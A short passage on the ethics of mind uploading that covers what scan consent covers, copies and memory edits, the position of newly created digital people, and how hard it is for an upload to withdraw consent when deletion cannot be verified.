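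Agreeing to a scan shouldn't count as agreeing to everything the scan makes possible. Someone might accept one digital life but refuse to have copies, run at a different speed or let anyone edit their memories. Each copy would also need its own right to refuse later changes. New digital people couldn't consent to being created, any more than babies can, so they would depend on a minimum allowance and the right to stop running.

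Withdrawing consent would be especially hard, because an upload who wants to stop for good needs the custodian to delete every copy of the scan and cannot check that it has done so.
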